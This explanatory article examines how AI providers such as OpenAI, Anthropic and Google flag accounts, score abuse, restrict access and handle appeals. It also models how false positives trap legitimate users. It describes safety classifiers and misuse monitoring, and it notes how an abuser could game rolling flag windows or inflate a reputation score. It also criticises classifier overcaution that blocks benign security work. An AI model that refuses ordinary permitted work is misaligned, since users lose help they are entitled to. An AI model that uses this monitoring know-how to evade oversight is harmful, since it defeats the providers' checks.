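# Permanent low-trust status in AI products: how accounts become trapped and how they can regain access

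## How account flags, abuse scores and restriction tiers work

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), monitor how people use them and keep some of the results on each account's record. Software does most of this monitoring. An account with a bad enough record loses access in stages. Its owner may get more refusals, lose the strongest models, or be suspended or permanently banned. The practice dates back to at least 2023, when the *GPT-4 Technical Report* described warnings, temporary suspensions and, in severe cases, bans for users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke OpenAI's policies.

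An account is in a low-trust state when a provider treats it as riskier than a new or ordinary account. Some of these states end after a week, others last until the user proves something or wins an appeal, and a few never end. Permanence matters most for people who broke no rule, and there will always be some. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that the company's detection both flags harmless use and misses harmful use.

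### From one flagged request to a restricted account

Suppose a security tester employed by a bank asks an AI model to help show that a flaw in the bank's own software is exploitable. A classifier, a smaller automated model running alongside the main one, gives the request a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The provider chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts. If the tester's request scores above it, the system may block the answer and may also add a flag to the account. A flag is a record that a detector or reviewer judged some activity on the account to be suspicious or against the rules.

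A false positive is a flag or restriction placed on a user who did not break the rule in question. A false negative is a breach that the detector misses. Lowering the threshold for a flag produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity while it works. Set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces (logs of an AI agent's steps), the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful test samples, compared with 72.7% for a second language model reading the text. If it flagged the full 5%, a legitimate user who ran 200 similar tasks would collect about ten flags.

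Providers sometimes choose to flag too much rather than too little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to fire on requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". Providers can narrow the margin later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that, in the company's tests, sent about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model. When a single benign request is blocked, the user loses one good answer. If the provider also stores the flag against the account, the harm is greater, because the flag depends on that day's threshold as well as the user's behavior, and it can stay on the account after the threshold changes.

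An abuse score is a number that estimates how likely an account is to cause harm, based on stored flags and other signals. It often includes the user's violation rate, according to Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, who describe monitoring at Anthropic in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Behaviour surrounding the flags can also count. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests that the model has already refused, and for sudden changes in a session's apparent purpose.

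OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards because attackers could use them, but a simplified score shows the main design choices:

S(t) = Σ sᵢ · cᵢ · d(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over all flags on the account. For each flag i, sᵢ is the severity of the suspected violation, cᵢ is the detector's confidence, and tᵢ is the date of the flag. The decay function d determines how an old flag loses weight or expires. With a half-life of 90 days, a flag counts for half its original weight after three months and a quarter after six. If d always equals 1, the score can rise but never fall, however well the user behaves.

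Suppose the tester's score now crosses a second threshold, the one for accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, for biological, chemical and cyber risks, this may lead to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. Whether a person reviews the account before a penalty is applied depends on the product and the type of risk. For suspected violence, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). But under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may limit the tester's access while the review is still going on.

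The outcome is a restriction tier, a level of reduced access such as stricter filters, a weaker model, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI lists extra monitoring, tighter blocking, loss of the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, suspension and a ban. It also trained GPT-6 Astra with a more cautious refusal setting, which it switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will catch some valuable defensive work. Other systems count strikes, which are violations that move an account up a fixed ladder of penalties. Strikes make the outcome easier to predict than a score does, but they take less account of the detector's confidence.

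The last step, if it happens, is a notice to the customer. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed that abusive behaviour has reached a threshold. A stricter refusal setting is harder to recognise than a ban. Without a notice, the tester sees only that the model has become less helpful, and has no reason to appeal.

### Why providers judge accounts as well as requests

A system that judged each request alone and then forgot it would trap nobody. Providers have two main reasons for not building one.

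The first is that intent often shows only across many requests. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The request looks the same whether it is a routine test of the site or one of thousands of clicks in a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) makes the same point about automated influence operations. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into something harmful. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 because checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was not sufficient.

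The second reason is that repeat abusers are more likely to get past a safeguard. If a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 harmful attempts, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Only restricting the person, rather than the request, prevents further attempts. OpenAI takes a similar view of biological weapons. It is less worried about one response getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on bans as well as refusals to interrupt that help.

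Both reasons are sound, but they don't cleanly separate attackers from persistent innocent users. People whose legitimate requests are refused, like the security tester, tend to rephrase them, and this leaves much the same trace as an attempt to bypass the safeguard.

An account also doesn't always represent one person. Many businesses use an API, an interface for building a model into their own products, and one API account may serve thousands of end users. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. OpenAI asks these customers to send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that it can restrict one user without restricting the others. Someone who steals a customer's password can also add flags to that customer's record by misusing the account.

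### States, transitions and exits

It helps to picture four boxes in a row, with arrows between them:

ordinary → warned → restricted → banned

An ordinary account has full access and no active flags that count against it. A warned account usually keeps its access, but it is already in a low-trust state because the next violation will bring a heavier penalty. A restricted account has lost some access, temporarily or indefinitely, and a banned account has lost all of it. Arrows to the right are penalties, which can skip a box, as when a provider bans someone outright for a serious offence. Arrows to the left are exits, meaning any route out of a low-trust state.

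Exits come in three kinds:

- **Passage of time.** The restriction lapses or the flags decay. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for limits on access to its cyber models.
- **New evidence.** The user supplies a fact that the provider lacked. When OpenAI disables an account over a missing identity or age check, the account can come back once the owner completes the check.
- **Review.** Someone reconsiders the decision. A user whom Anthropic has banned can log in and fill out an appeal form.

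In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that can't be left once entered. AI products contain at least one. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policy, it blocks that person's safety identifier from its models, and it states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A business whose customer is blocked by mistake therefore has no way to appeal the block on that identifier.

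Practically absorbing states cause much more of the trouble. They have an exit on paper, but few legitimate users can use it within a reasonable time. Suppose a wrongly banned user has a constant 2% chance of getting out each month. The average wait is then 50 months, and 78% of such users are still banned after a year. Most people will give up before they regain access.

An unverified complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, illustrates how this might happen. The writer, a recruiter for security jobs, reports pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT, losing the account for "Cyber Abuse", and receiving a form reply that rejected the appeal and ruled out further ones. OpenAI may have had reasons that the recruiter does not mention. If the story is accurate, the recruiter could appeal only once and then had no way to regain access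 to the account.

Two figures help show whether exits from restricted status work. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that reverse the original decision. It is a poor estimate of the overall error rate because it leaves out people who never appealed. The reoffence rate is the share of penalised or restored users found to break the rules again within a stated period. If 1,000 users regain access and the provider catches 50 of them in a new violation within 90 days, the 90-day rate is 5%. This rate can include false detections. A classifier that wrongly flagged the tester's work once will probably do so again, so an innocent user who regained access can be counted as a repeat offender.

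### What credit, moderation and fraud records can teach

AI companies have published little about what happens to restricted users, so the best evidence on several design questions comes from older systems. Lenders and lawmakers have had to decide how long a missed payment should count on a credit record, and later repayments show how well old missed payments predict new ones. Social media strikes provide evidence on warnings, escalating penalties and appeals among very large numbers of users. Fraud markers, which banks and other firms share, show what happens when other companies act on one company's suspicion of a person.

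These comparisons only partly apply to AI accounts, because conversations with a model are mostly private. Readers can report or defend a social media post, but only the author and people the provider allows can see a flagged chat. Human review is therefore scarce. Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged traffic impractical at scale and a possible privacy problem, and some of Anthropic's business customers want only their own staff to read what the detectors flag.

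The harm is also often only potential. When OpenAI's reviewers assess a conversation about violence, they have to judge whether the user "may carry out" a violent act, whereas a lender responds to a payment that has already been missed.

The provider also rarely learns what happened afterwards. A lender finds out whether a loan is repaid, but usually no later event shows whether it was right to block a question about a software flaw. Anthropic is a partial exception because it sometimes confirms a case by comparing its own records with outside reports on threats. For most accounts, the best available check is a human reviewer's opinion, which Sumers and colleagues used to evaluate their own system. The reviewer works largely from the same conversation that the classifier read and can make the same mistake.

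## Listing every restriction and its way out

An audit of a restriction system starts with a list of every state an account can be in, including the minor ones. For each state, the auditor records what puts a user in, who loses access, what notice they get, what lets them out and how long that takes. A blank under "what lets them out" is the most important thing to find, because a team can create a permanent restriction without deciding to.

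People inside a company should fill in the list from the enforcement code and the account database, then compare it with the public help pages. A way out that exists only in an internal tool does little for users who don't know to ask for it. Outsiders have only the published rules, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish enough of theirs for a useful first version of the list.

The auditor should record how far each penalty reaches. The same suspicious request might lead a provider to withhold a single answer, or to block one person's access, a whole company's access, or an email account that has nothing to do with AI. The list should also include any deadline that runs while the user is locked out, such as a date for deleting their files, because regaining access after six months won't recover files deleted after three.

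Sorting the states is harder than listing them. A state is temporary if it ends by itself or after a step that most legitimate users can complete. An auditor may be able to identify an absorbing state from the published rules alone. To show that a state is practically absorbing, the auditor needs to know what share of legitimate users got out within, say, 30 days, and usually only the provider has that data.

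That share can be low even when reviewers do their job well. Suppose 90% of wrongly restricted users receive a notice, 80% of those manage to file an appeal, half of the appeals get an answer within 30 days, and reviewers correct 60% of the mistakes they see. Only about 22% of wrongly restricted users would then have the restriction lifted within 30 days (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). Answering every appeal within 30 days would raise that to about 43%, more than the 36% that perfect reviewers would achieve at the original speed.

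No such data is public for the three companies. The table at the end of this section therefore labels a restriction "possibly practically absorbing" if the only exit is a provider decision with no published deadline, or if the provider names no exit but doesn't rule one out.

### OpenAI

OpenAI sorts businesses' API requests by biological and chemical risk. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5.

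The seven days are a grace period before the penalty. OpenAI doesn't say how long the penalty lasts or how an organisation can regain access. It runs a special access programme for life-science work that needs fewer restrictions, but doesn't say whether joining would reverse a cut-off. It is also unclear which models the rule covers, because OpenAI's wording refers to GPT-5 while the code samples beside it use a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

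OpenAI can also act against a single end user of a business. The mildest measure is to delay an answer while OpenAI runs more checks, then release it or stop the request. The most severe is to block the user's safety identifier, which OpenAI says it cannot currently undo. The business chooses the identifier, often by scrambling the customer's email address, so it could technically give a wrongly blocked customer a new one. This is risky, because OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI sends notices about an identifier to the business, so the customer may never learn what happened.

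When suspicious activity passes a threshold in OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, the company may revoke access to its most cyber-capable API models for seven days. Further requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. If the business sends no safety identifiers, everyone in the organisation may lose access. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anyone affected can ask support to restore access before the seven days are up.

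This is the clearest exit in OpenAI's rules because the restriction ends on a set date and the user doesn't have to persuade anyone. The main gap is that OpenAI doesn't state whether the old flags still count from the eighth day. If they do, the security tester from the previous section could return to work, trigger one more false positive and be restricted for another week.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the tester might instead get a weaker model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes how OpenAI's classifiers sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cyber skills. After repeated flags, OpenAI rerouted every request from the account until the restriction ended or the user resolved the flags through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security workers. Users could spot the switch from an in-app notice or the model's name in the logs. Vaughan's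 description dates from April 2026, and the models have changed since. OpenAI still ties its extra cyber and biology checks partly to recent account activity, without defining "recent".

Some users will struggle to tell whether a flag caused them to lose a model. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* lists several possible reasons, including a usage limit, a suspected breach of the terms, a security concern and a change of payment details. OpenAI advises people to check that they comply with the terms, secure the account and try again after a few hours. This is good advice after a billing change, but a wrongly flagged user could follow all of it and still have a weaker model.

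The audit should also cover the rules of Trusted Access, because it is one of the two ways out of account-wide rerouting. When OpenAI launched the programme, it acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it was still adjusting them. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red, which need separate approval. Individual applicants need an eligible paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key before they can begin identity verification.

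If verification fails, the applicant can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI states that support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. A rejected applicant keeps ordinary ChatGPT access, so rejection alone doesn't create a low-trust state. But if OpenAI already reroutes a user's requests, rejection leaves waiting as the only way out, and OpenAI doesn't publish how long the wait lasts.

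People can also lose Daybreak access without doing anything suspicious. An approved user who no longer has a qualifying security key can lose approval, and must then fix the setup, verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI also removed access from some Blue accounts after it corrected a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told the owners to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. An auditor should list provider errors as a separate cause of restriction, and providers should offer a separate way to regain access after them. OpenAI could, for example, have let these users keep their access while it checked them again.

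For ChatGPT accounts in general, OpenAI uses warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures. Users can contest a warning, but OpenAI doesn't say when an uncontested one stops counting. Many people will probably ignore a warning while their account still works, and may learn how much it mattered only when a second mistake closes the account.

A temporary suspension ends after a period that OpenAI's general rules don't specify. Until then, the user can appeal through a link in the notification email. The owner of a closed account can request a review the same way, or through a form if they can't access the email. OpenAI doesn't promise to answer a closure appeal by any particular date, and it describes no later chance to try again if the review fails. The recruiter in the previous section reported this outcome. The section on appeals covers how often such reviews succeed.

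Safety summaries are the hardest of OpenAI's low-trust states for a user to notice. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or danger to others. ChatGPT can draw on these notes in later conversations and respond more cautiously. This counts as a low-trust state, although much of its purpose is to protect the user.

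OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. It also doesn't describe any notice to the user or any way to correct a summary. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors. Those errors may do little harm at present, since OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. OpenAI may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where an incorrect summary could prevent a researcher from getting useful answers for as long as OpenAI kept it.

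### Anthropic

Anthropic's lightest account-level restriction is a set of enhanced safety filters, which make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules. Anthropic describes the filters as temporary and removes them after "a period of no or few violations", without requiring a request from the user or a review of the case.

The wording leaves out the length of the period and the number of violations that counts as "few". An innocent user who sends many requests on a sensitive subject may never go a full period without a flag, especially while the filters are more sensitive than usual. A rule that tolerates a few violations gives that person a chance, depending on how many Anthropic allows. Anthropic also doesn't promise to tell users when it switches the filters on or off.

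Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy, and users can dispute a warning by email. Its published rules, like OpenAI's, give no expiry date. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated policy violations, breaches of its terms of service, and signing up from a country it doesn't support. Appealing a ban requires a login, which probably reduces fake appeals but excludes anyone who can no longer sign in, for example because a thief changed the login details before misusing the account.

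Anthropic currently warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal, but doesn't say how long is normal. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data without contacting support, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. Exporting data doesn't restore access to Claude, but it keeps someone who was wrongly banned from also losing months of saved work, even if nobody ever reads their appeal.

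Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members then lose access to that organisation even if their own accounts are in good standing. They see the hold when they log in and can click a button to request a review. The button is easy to find, but Anthropic again doesn't say how long a reply will take. For a company that runs its customer service on Claude, whether a reply takes an hour or a week would matter more than anything else about the process.

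### Google

In February 2026, Google cut off some subscribers' accounts on Antigravity, an app in which AI agents write software. These subscribers had connected their Antigravity logins to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Google said this heavy use had overwhelmed the service for other customers, VentureBeat reported. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google sent no warning emails first. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said the company had targeted accounts where most of the activity didn't come from Antigravity itself.

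Google initially suggested that only "eligible" users could regain access. On 27 February, it announced that it would restore access for everyone it had recently restricted for using third-party tools. The announcement, reproduced by DeepakNess, also promised "clear steps for users to restore their account" in future. A reply in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, described the restoration as a system-wide automated unban.

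In later cases, users could regain access by submitting a self-certification form. *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* describes ticking "Yes, I understand" to acknowledge the rule on third-party tools. Such a form takes the provider almost no effort and can, in principle, work within minutes. It suits people who broke a rule they hadn't known about and are willing to stop, and they may well have been the majority here.

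Acknowledging the rule through a checkbox suits falsely flagged users much less well. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, written by a user who denies breaking the rule, describes a checkbox with no space to explain. Such users can acknowledge a rule they say they never broke or look for another channel. Ticking the box may restore access, but it doesn't tell Google about a faulty detector, which may then flag the same person again.

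Some users report that the restoration process failed. The writer who ticked the box says they submitted the form several times and got no response. In *Request for Account Review*, another user admits connecting an outside tool and says they lost access in mid-April but never received a notice or a restoration form. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people whose forms worked had little reason to post, so the complaints can't show how often the process fails. An auditor could still use them to test, for example, whether every restricted user receives the form and whether every submission gets a reply.

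Google changed its rules again after a dispute at the end of November. On 28 November, a developer named Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and said it had nothing to do with AI use, although many developers had assumed that he lost his email for breaking an Antigravity rule. On 30 November, Google added that its standard response to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable only that service.

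The next day Google rewrote the Antigravity terms. The old version allowed it to suspend or terminate a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is a command-line tool for Google's models). Sharma reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (2026) that the new clause limits the penalty to Antigravity access, offers an appeal and rules out any effect on the wider Google account. This is an improvement, because a mistaken flag in a coding tool should no longer lock anyone out of their email. The clause doesn't set a deadline for Google to answer appeals or distinguish a first violation from a second.

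The new terms don't cover the kind of lock Dunnagan experienced. Copes (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* that Dunnagan had left the account unused for some time, then activated a free trial on it, which set off Google's fraud detection. According to the message on his screen, Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027, about eleven months later. A lock like this is temporary for someone who passes a check or wins an appeal in time, but it can become permanent for anyone else, since there may be no account left to restore.

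Google is responding by offering text-message verification to more locked-out users. According to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, this will let people solve such problems "in seconds". If it works, it is a much better way out than an appeal, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer. It won't help users who have lost their phone number, or whom Google suspects of something a phone number can't disprove. Dunnagan regained access within a day, but that is weak evidence about the usual wait. As Sharma points out, he had a viral post and a contact at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) also mentions users who say files and emails were missing when they regained their accounts, although Google says a temporary lock deletes nothing.

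Under a February 2026 version of its Gemini API policy, Google first emails the customer to understand their use, and can then temporarily limit or suspend access. As a last resort, it may permanently close access to the API "and other Google services". Notices of suspension or closure include an appeal link. If that wording still applies, a developer could lose more than the service they misused, which contradicts Google's November statement.

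Google may ask business customers of its cloud platform for clarification about flagged prompts. It may suspend or terminate a customer's access, including to other cloud services, if the customer doesn't fix the problem or if the abuse is severe or repeated. These rules don't describe how to regain access.

How long a provider keeps its data can also limit an appeal. Google stores Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days to detect violations. A developer who appeals in the third month may be asking for a review of conversations that Google has deleted, unless it kept a copy for the case. A provider can avoid this by keeping the evidence for as long as the restriction lasts, or by lifting the restriction when it deletes the evidence.

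### The completed audit

None of the three companies states in these rules how long a single flag or warning counts against an account, or how quickly it answers appeals. They also keep most of their thresholds private, which is easy to defend. The case for hiding how long flags last is weaker, because an attacker who waited for old flags to expire would have to stop misusing the account in the meantime. Publishing typical reply times for appeals would barely help attackers, and would let everyone else judge whether appealing is a workable way to regain access.

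The table shows the main states under the rules as of early December 2026, except that the Gemini API row uses the February version.

| State | What puts a user in | Who is affected | Notice | Way out | Time to exit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** biology and chemistry cut-off | High-risk requests that continue after a warning, usually for seven days | Whole organisation | Email and error | None stated | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
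| **OpenAI:** blocked safety identifier | High-confidence violation | One end user of a business | Sent to the business | None | Never | Absorbing |
| **OpenAI:** cyber suspension | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Organisation or one end user | Error code; prior warnings if only one user is suspended | Time, or a request to support | Seven days or less | Temporary |
| **OpenAI:** account-wide rerouting | Repeated flags | One account | Message in the app | Time, or Trusted Access | Undisclosed | Temporary |
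| **OpenAI:** failed Daybreak verification | Unsuccessful identity check | One applicant | Shown during the check | Another attempt, if offered | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **OpenAI:** warning | Suspected violation | One account | Email | Appeal; no expiry stated | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **OpenAI:** temporary safety suspension | Safety concern | One account | Email | Time or appeal | Undisclosed | Temporary |
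| **OpenAI:** permanent closure | Policy violation or repeated misuse | One account | Email | Review | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **OpenAI:** safety summary | Signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others | One user | None described | Time | "Limited", length undisclosed | Temporary |
| **Anthropic:** enhanced filters | Repeated violations | One user | No commitment | A period of no or few violations | Undisclosed | Temporary, if false flags are rare |
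| **Anthropic:** warning | Suspected violation | One user or a whole API account | Yes | Email to Anthropic; no expiry stated | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **Anthropic:** ban | Repeated violations, breach of terms or unsupported location | One account | Shown at login | Appeal form, after login | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **Anthropic:** organisation on hold | Unusual activity | All members | Shown at login | Request for review | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
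| **Google:** Antigravity suspension | Breach of Antigravity's terms | One user, Antigravity only | Prior warning is the stated standard | Appeal | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **Google:** whole-account lock | Suspected hijacking or abuse | One user, all Google services | Shown at login | Text-message check or appeal | Seconds by text message; undisclosed for appeals | Temporary, but absorbing after deletion |
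| **Google:** Gemini API closure | Serious violation | One customer, possibly including other Google services | Yes, with appeal link | Appeal | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |
| **Google:** cloud suspension or termination | Unresolved, repeated or severe abuse | One business customer | Google may ask for clarification | None stated | Undisclosed | Possibly practically absorbing |

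## Estimating how many legitimate users will be trapped

An audit shows which restrictions are hard to leave. Before launch, a designer also needs to know roughly how many legitimate users will end up in them, which a short calculation can estimate. The inputs in the worked examples below are invented unless a source is cited. A real team would use the same methods with its own measurements.

### Why most restrictions can be wrong even with a good detector

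Suppose a product has 10 million users, and 0.1% of them are abusers. In its first year, the system restricts 90% of the abusers and mistakenly restricts 0.2% of everyone else.

- **Abusers restricted:** 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 9,000
- **Legitimate users restricted:** 9,990,000 × 0.002 = 19,980
- **Share of restrictions that are correct:** 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 19,980) = 31%

More than two-thirds of the restricted users did nothing wrong, even though the system restricted only 0.2% of legitimate users. There are 999 legitimate users for every abuser, so that 0.2% amounts to about two wrongly restricted users per abuser. Failing to account for how rare abusers are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well a system for detecting computer break-ins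 can perform. Here too, catching every abuser would raise the share of restrictions that are correct only from 31% to 33%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 47%.

A test on equal numbers of abusers and legitimate users can overstate the share of flags that will be correct after launch. If the team tried this detector on 1,000 of each, it would flag 900 abusers and two legitimate users, so 99.8% of its flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also reports what share of flags would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. A designer should make the same calculation for several possible shares of abusers, because nobody knows the true share before launch. With this detector, 82% of restrictions would be correct if 1% of users were abusers, and 4% if 0.01% were.

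*SITO* also does this calculation with the pessimistic ends of its error margins, which matters when a test finds no false positives. Zero false positives in 1,000 harmless cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.38%, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for proportions). At that rate, this product would wrongly restrict about 38,000 users.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set out how to respond to signals over time. Suppose the system restricted an account only after two separate detections, each as accurate as before. If the detections were independent, it would catch 8,100 abusers and only about 40 legitimate users.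 Waiting helps much less if the second detection tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. If half of the legitimate users with one false detection got a second, the system would restrict about 10,000 of them, and only 45% of restrictions would be correct.

### How rare false flags add up

The calculation so far treats a restriction as a single event. Many systems instead count flags over months or years, so even a very low error rate per request can lead them to close most heavy users' accounts.

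If a system wrongly flags one in every 20,000 requests, a legitimate user who makes 2,000 requests a month will receive a false flag every ten months on average. The system closes an account at its third flag, and flags never expire.

If flags arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k flags:

P(k flags) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

Here m is the average number of flags in the period. The account stays open with zero, one or two flags, so the probability of closure is:

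P(closed) = 1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2)

Over two years, m = 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, and the probability of being trapped is 1 − 0.0907 × 6.28, or 43%. Over five years, m = 6, and the probability is 1 − 0.00248 × 25, or 94%. Someone who makes 100 requests a month has a five-year risk of about 0.4%, so a permanent counter mostly traps the heaviest users.

Some published error rates are higher than one in 20,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on blocking jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), reports that its system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. If every refusal were a mistake and counted as a flag, our user would face a 94% chance of closure within six months. This is a worst case, since some of those refusals were presumably correct and a refusal may not leave a flag. The invented rate of one in 20,000 amounts to assuming that one refusal in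 ten becomes a false flag.

If each flag expires after three months, closure requires three flags within a three-month span. A new flag completes such a group only if at least two others arrived in the previous three months. The user averages 0.3 flags per three months, so the probability of at least two is 1 − e^(−0.3) × 1.3, or 3.7%. The user can expect six flags in five years, so the expected number that complete a group is 6 × 0.037, or 0.22. The probability of at least one can't be higher than the expected number, so the five-year risk of closure is at most about 22%.

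The true risk is lower because this method counts a run of four or five flags more than once. Statisticians call the largest number of events in any window of a given length a scan statistic. *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* recommends Alm's approximation for periods much longer than the window, and it gives a risk of about 16%. Expiry therefore cuts the risk from 94% to about 16% with the same detector. Whether three months is a sensible expiry period depends on how well old violations predict new ones, which a later section covers.

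### Three ways to remember a flag

The abuse score in the first section multiplies each flag by d, a decay function of the flag's age. If every flag has the same severity and confidence, the score is the sum of the values of d. The table compares three choices of d for a user who gets f = 0.1 false flags a month. The window and the half-life are both three months.

| Memory rule | Weight of a flag x months old | Average score after t months | This user after five years |
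|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent counter | d(x) = 1 | f · t | 6.0 |
| Rolling window of W months | d(x) = 1 if x < W, otherwise 0 | f · W, once t exceeds W | 0.3 |
| Exponential decay with half-life h | d(x) = 2^(−x/h) | f · h / ln 2, once t is much longer than h | 0.43 |

Under a permanent counter, the average score keeps rising for as long as the user stays. Under the other two rules it levels off, so an innocent user may stay below the threshold indefinitely.

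A rolling window is easy to explain because each flag has a fixed expiry date, such as 4 March, but abusers can easily exploit it. Someone who knows the rule can break the policy twice every three months and never reach three active flags. Exponential decay makes this harder. With one flag every six weeks and a three-month half-life, the score after each flag is 1, 1.71, 2.21 and then 2.56, so this abuser would cross a threshold of 2.4 at the fourth flag.

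Exponential decay needs its own thresholds, though. Three flags add up to exactly 3 only if they arrive at the same instant, so a team that switches from a window to decay and leaves the limit at three unintentionally makes the rule more lenient. The score also never reaches zero, so if the code lifts a restriction only at zero, the restriction is an absorbing state. The team should choose a positive score at which access returns. Three flags a month apart produce a score of 2.42, which takes just under four months to fall to 1 if no more flags arrive.

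### Counting good behaviour as well

All three rules ignore how much harmless activity took place between the flags. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online marketplaces that includes it:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the amount of positive feedback and s the amount of negative feedback. An account with no history scores 0.5, and the score moves towards 1 or 0 as evidence comes in.

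An AI provider could count each unflagged request as positive and each flagged one as negative. On average, our heavy user would get a third false flag after about 60,000 requests and would have a score of 0.9999. Someone with three flags in 30 requests would score 0.875. A three-flag limit would close both accounts, although the second looks far more suspicious.

A drawback of counting good behaviour is that people can manufacture it. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. An abuser of an AI product could do this more easily, with a script that sends thousands of harmless questions. Harmless traffic can reasonably offset a few weak flags, but it should not offset strong evidence of a serious violation.

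The basic score also responds slowly when people change. As ElSalamouny (2009) notes, the underlying model assumes that a person's probability of behaving well stays fixed. Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new item of feedback, the system multiplies the old totals by λ:

r_new = λ · r_old + rᵢ
s_new = λ · s_old + sᵢ

A forgetting factor, λ, gives each item a weight of λ^(n−i), where n is the number of items and i is the item's place in the sequence. If λ = 1, all items count equally, and if λ = 0, only the latest item counts. An account with 25 bad items followed by 25 good ones scores 0.5 with λ = 1 and 0.86 with λ = 0.9.

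In this design, feedback fades only as new feedback arrives. With λ = 0.999, a flag loses half its weight after about 693 further requests. Our heavy user makes that many in ten days, while someone who makes 100 requests a month needs almost seven months. A banned user can't make any requests, so their score stays where it was on the day of the ban. A provider that uses this method also needs to let flags fade over time, or banned users can't recover through the score.

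### How many users are restricted at any one time

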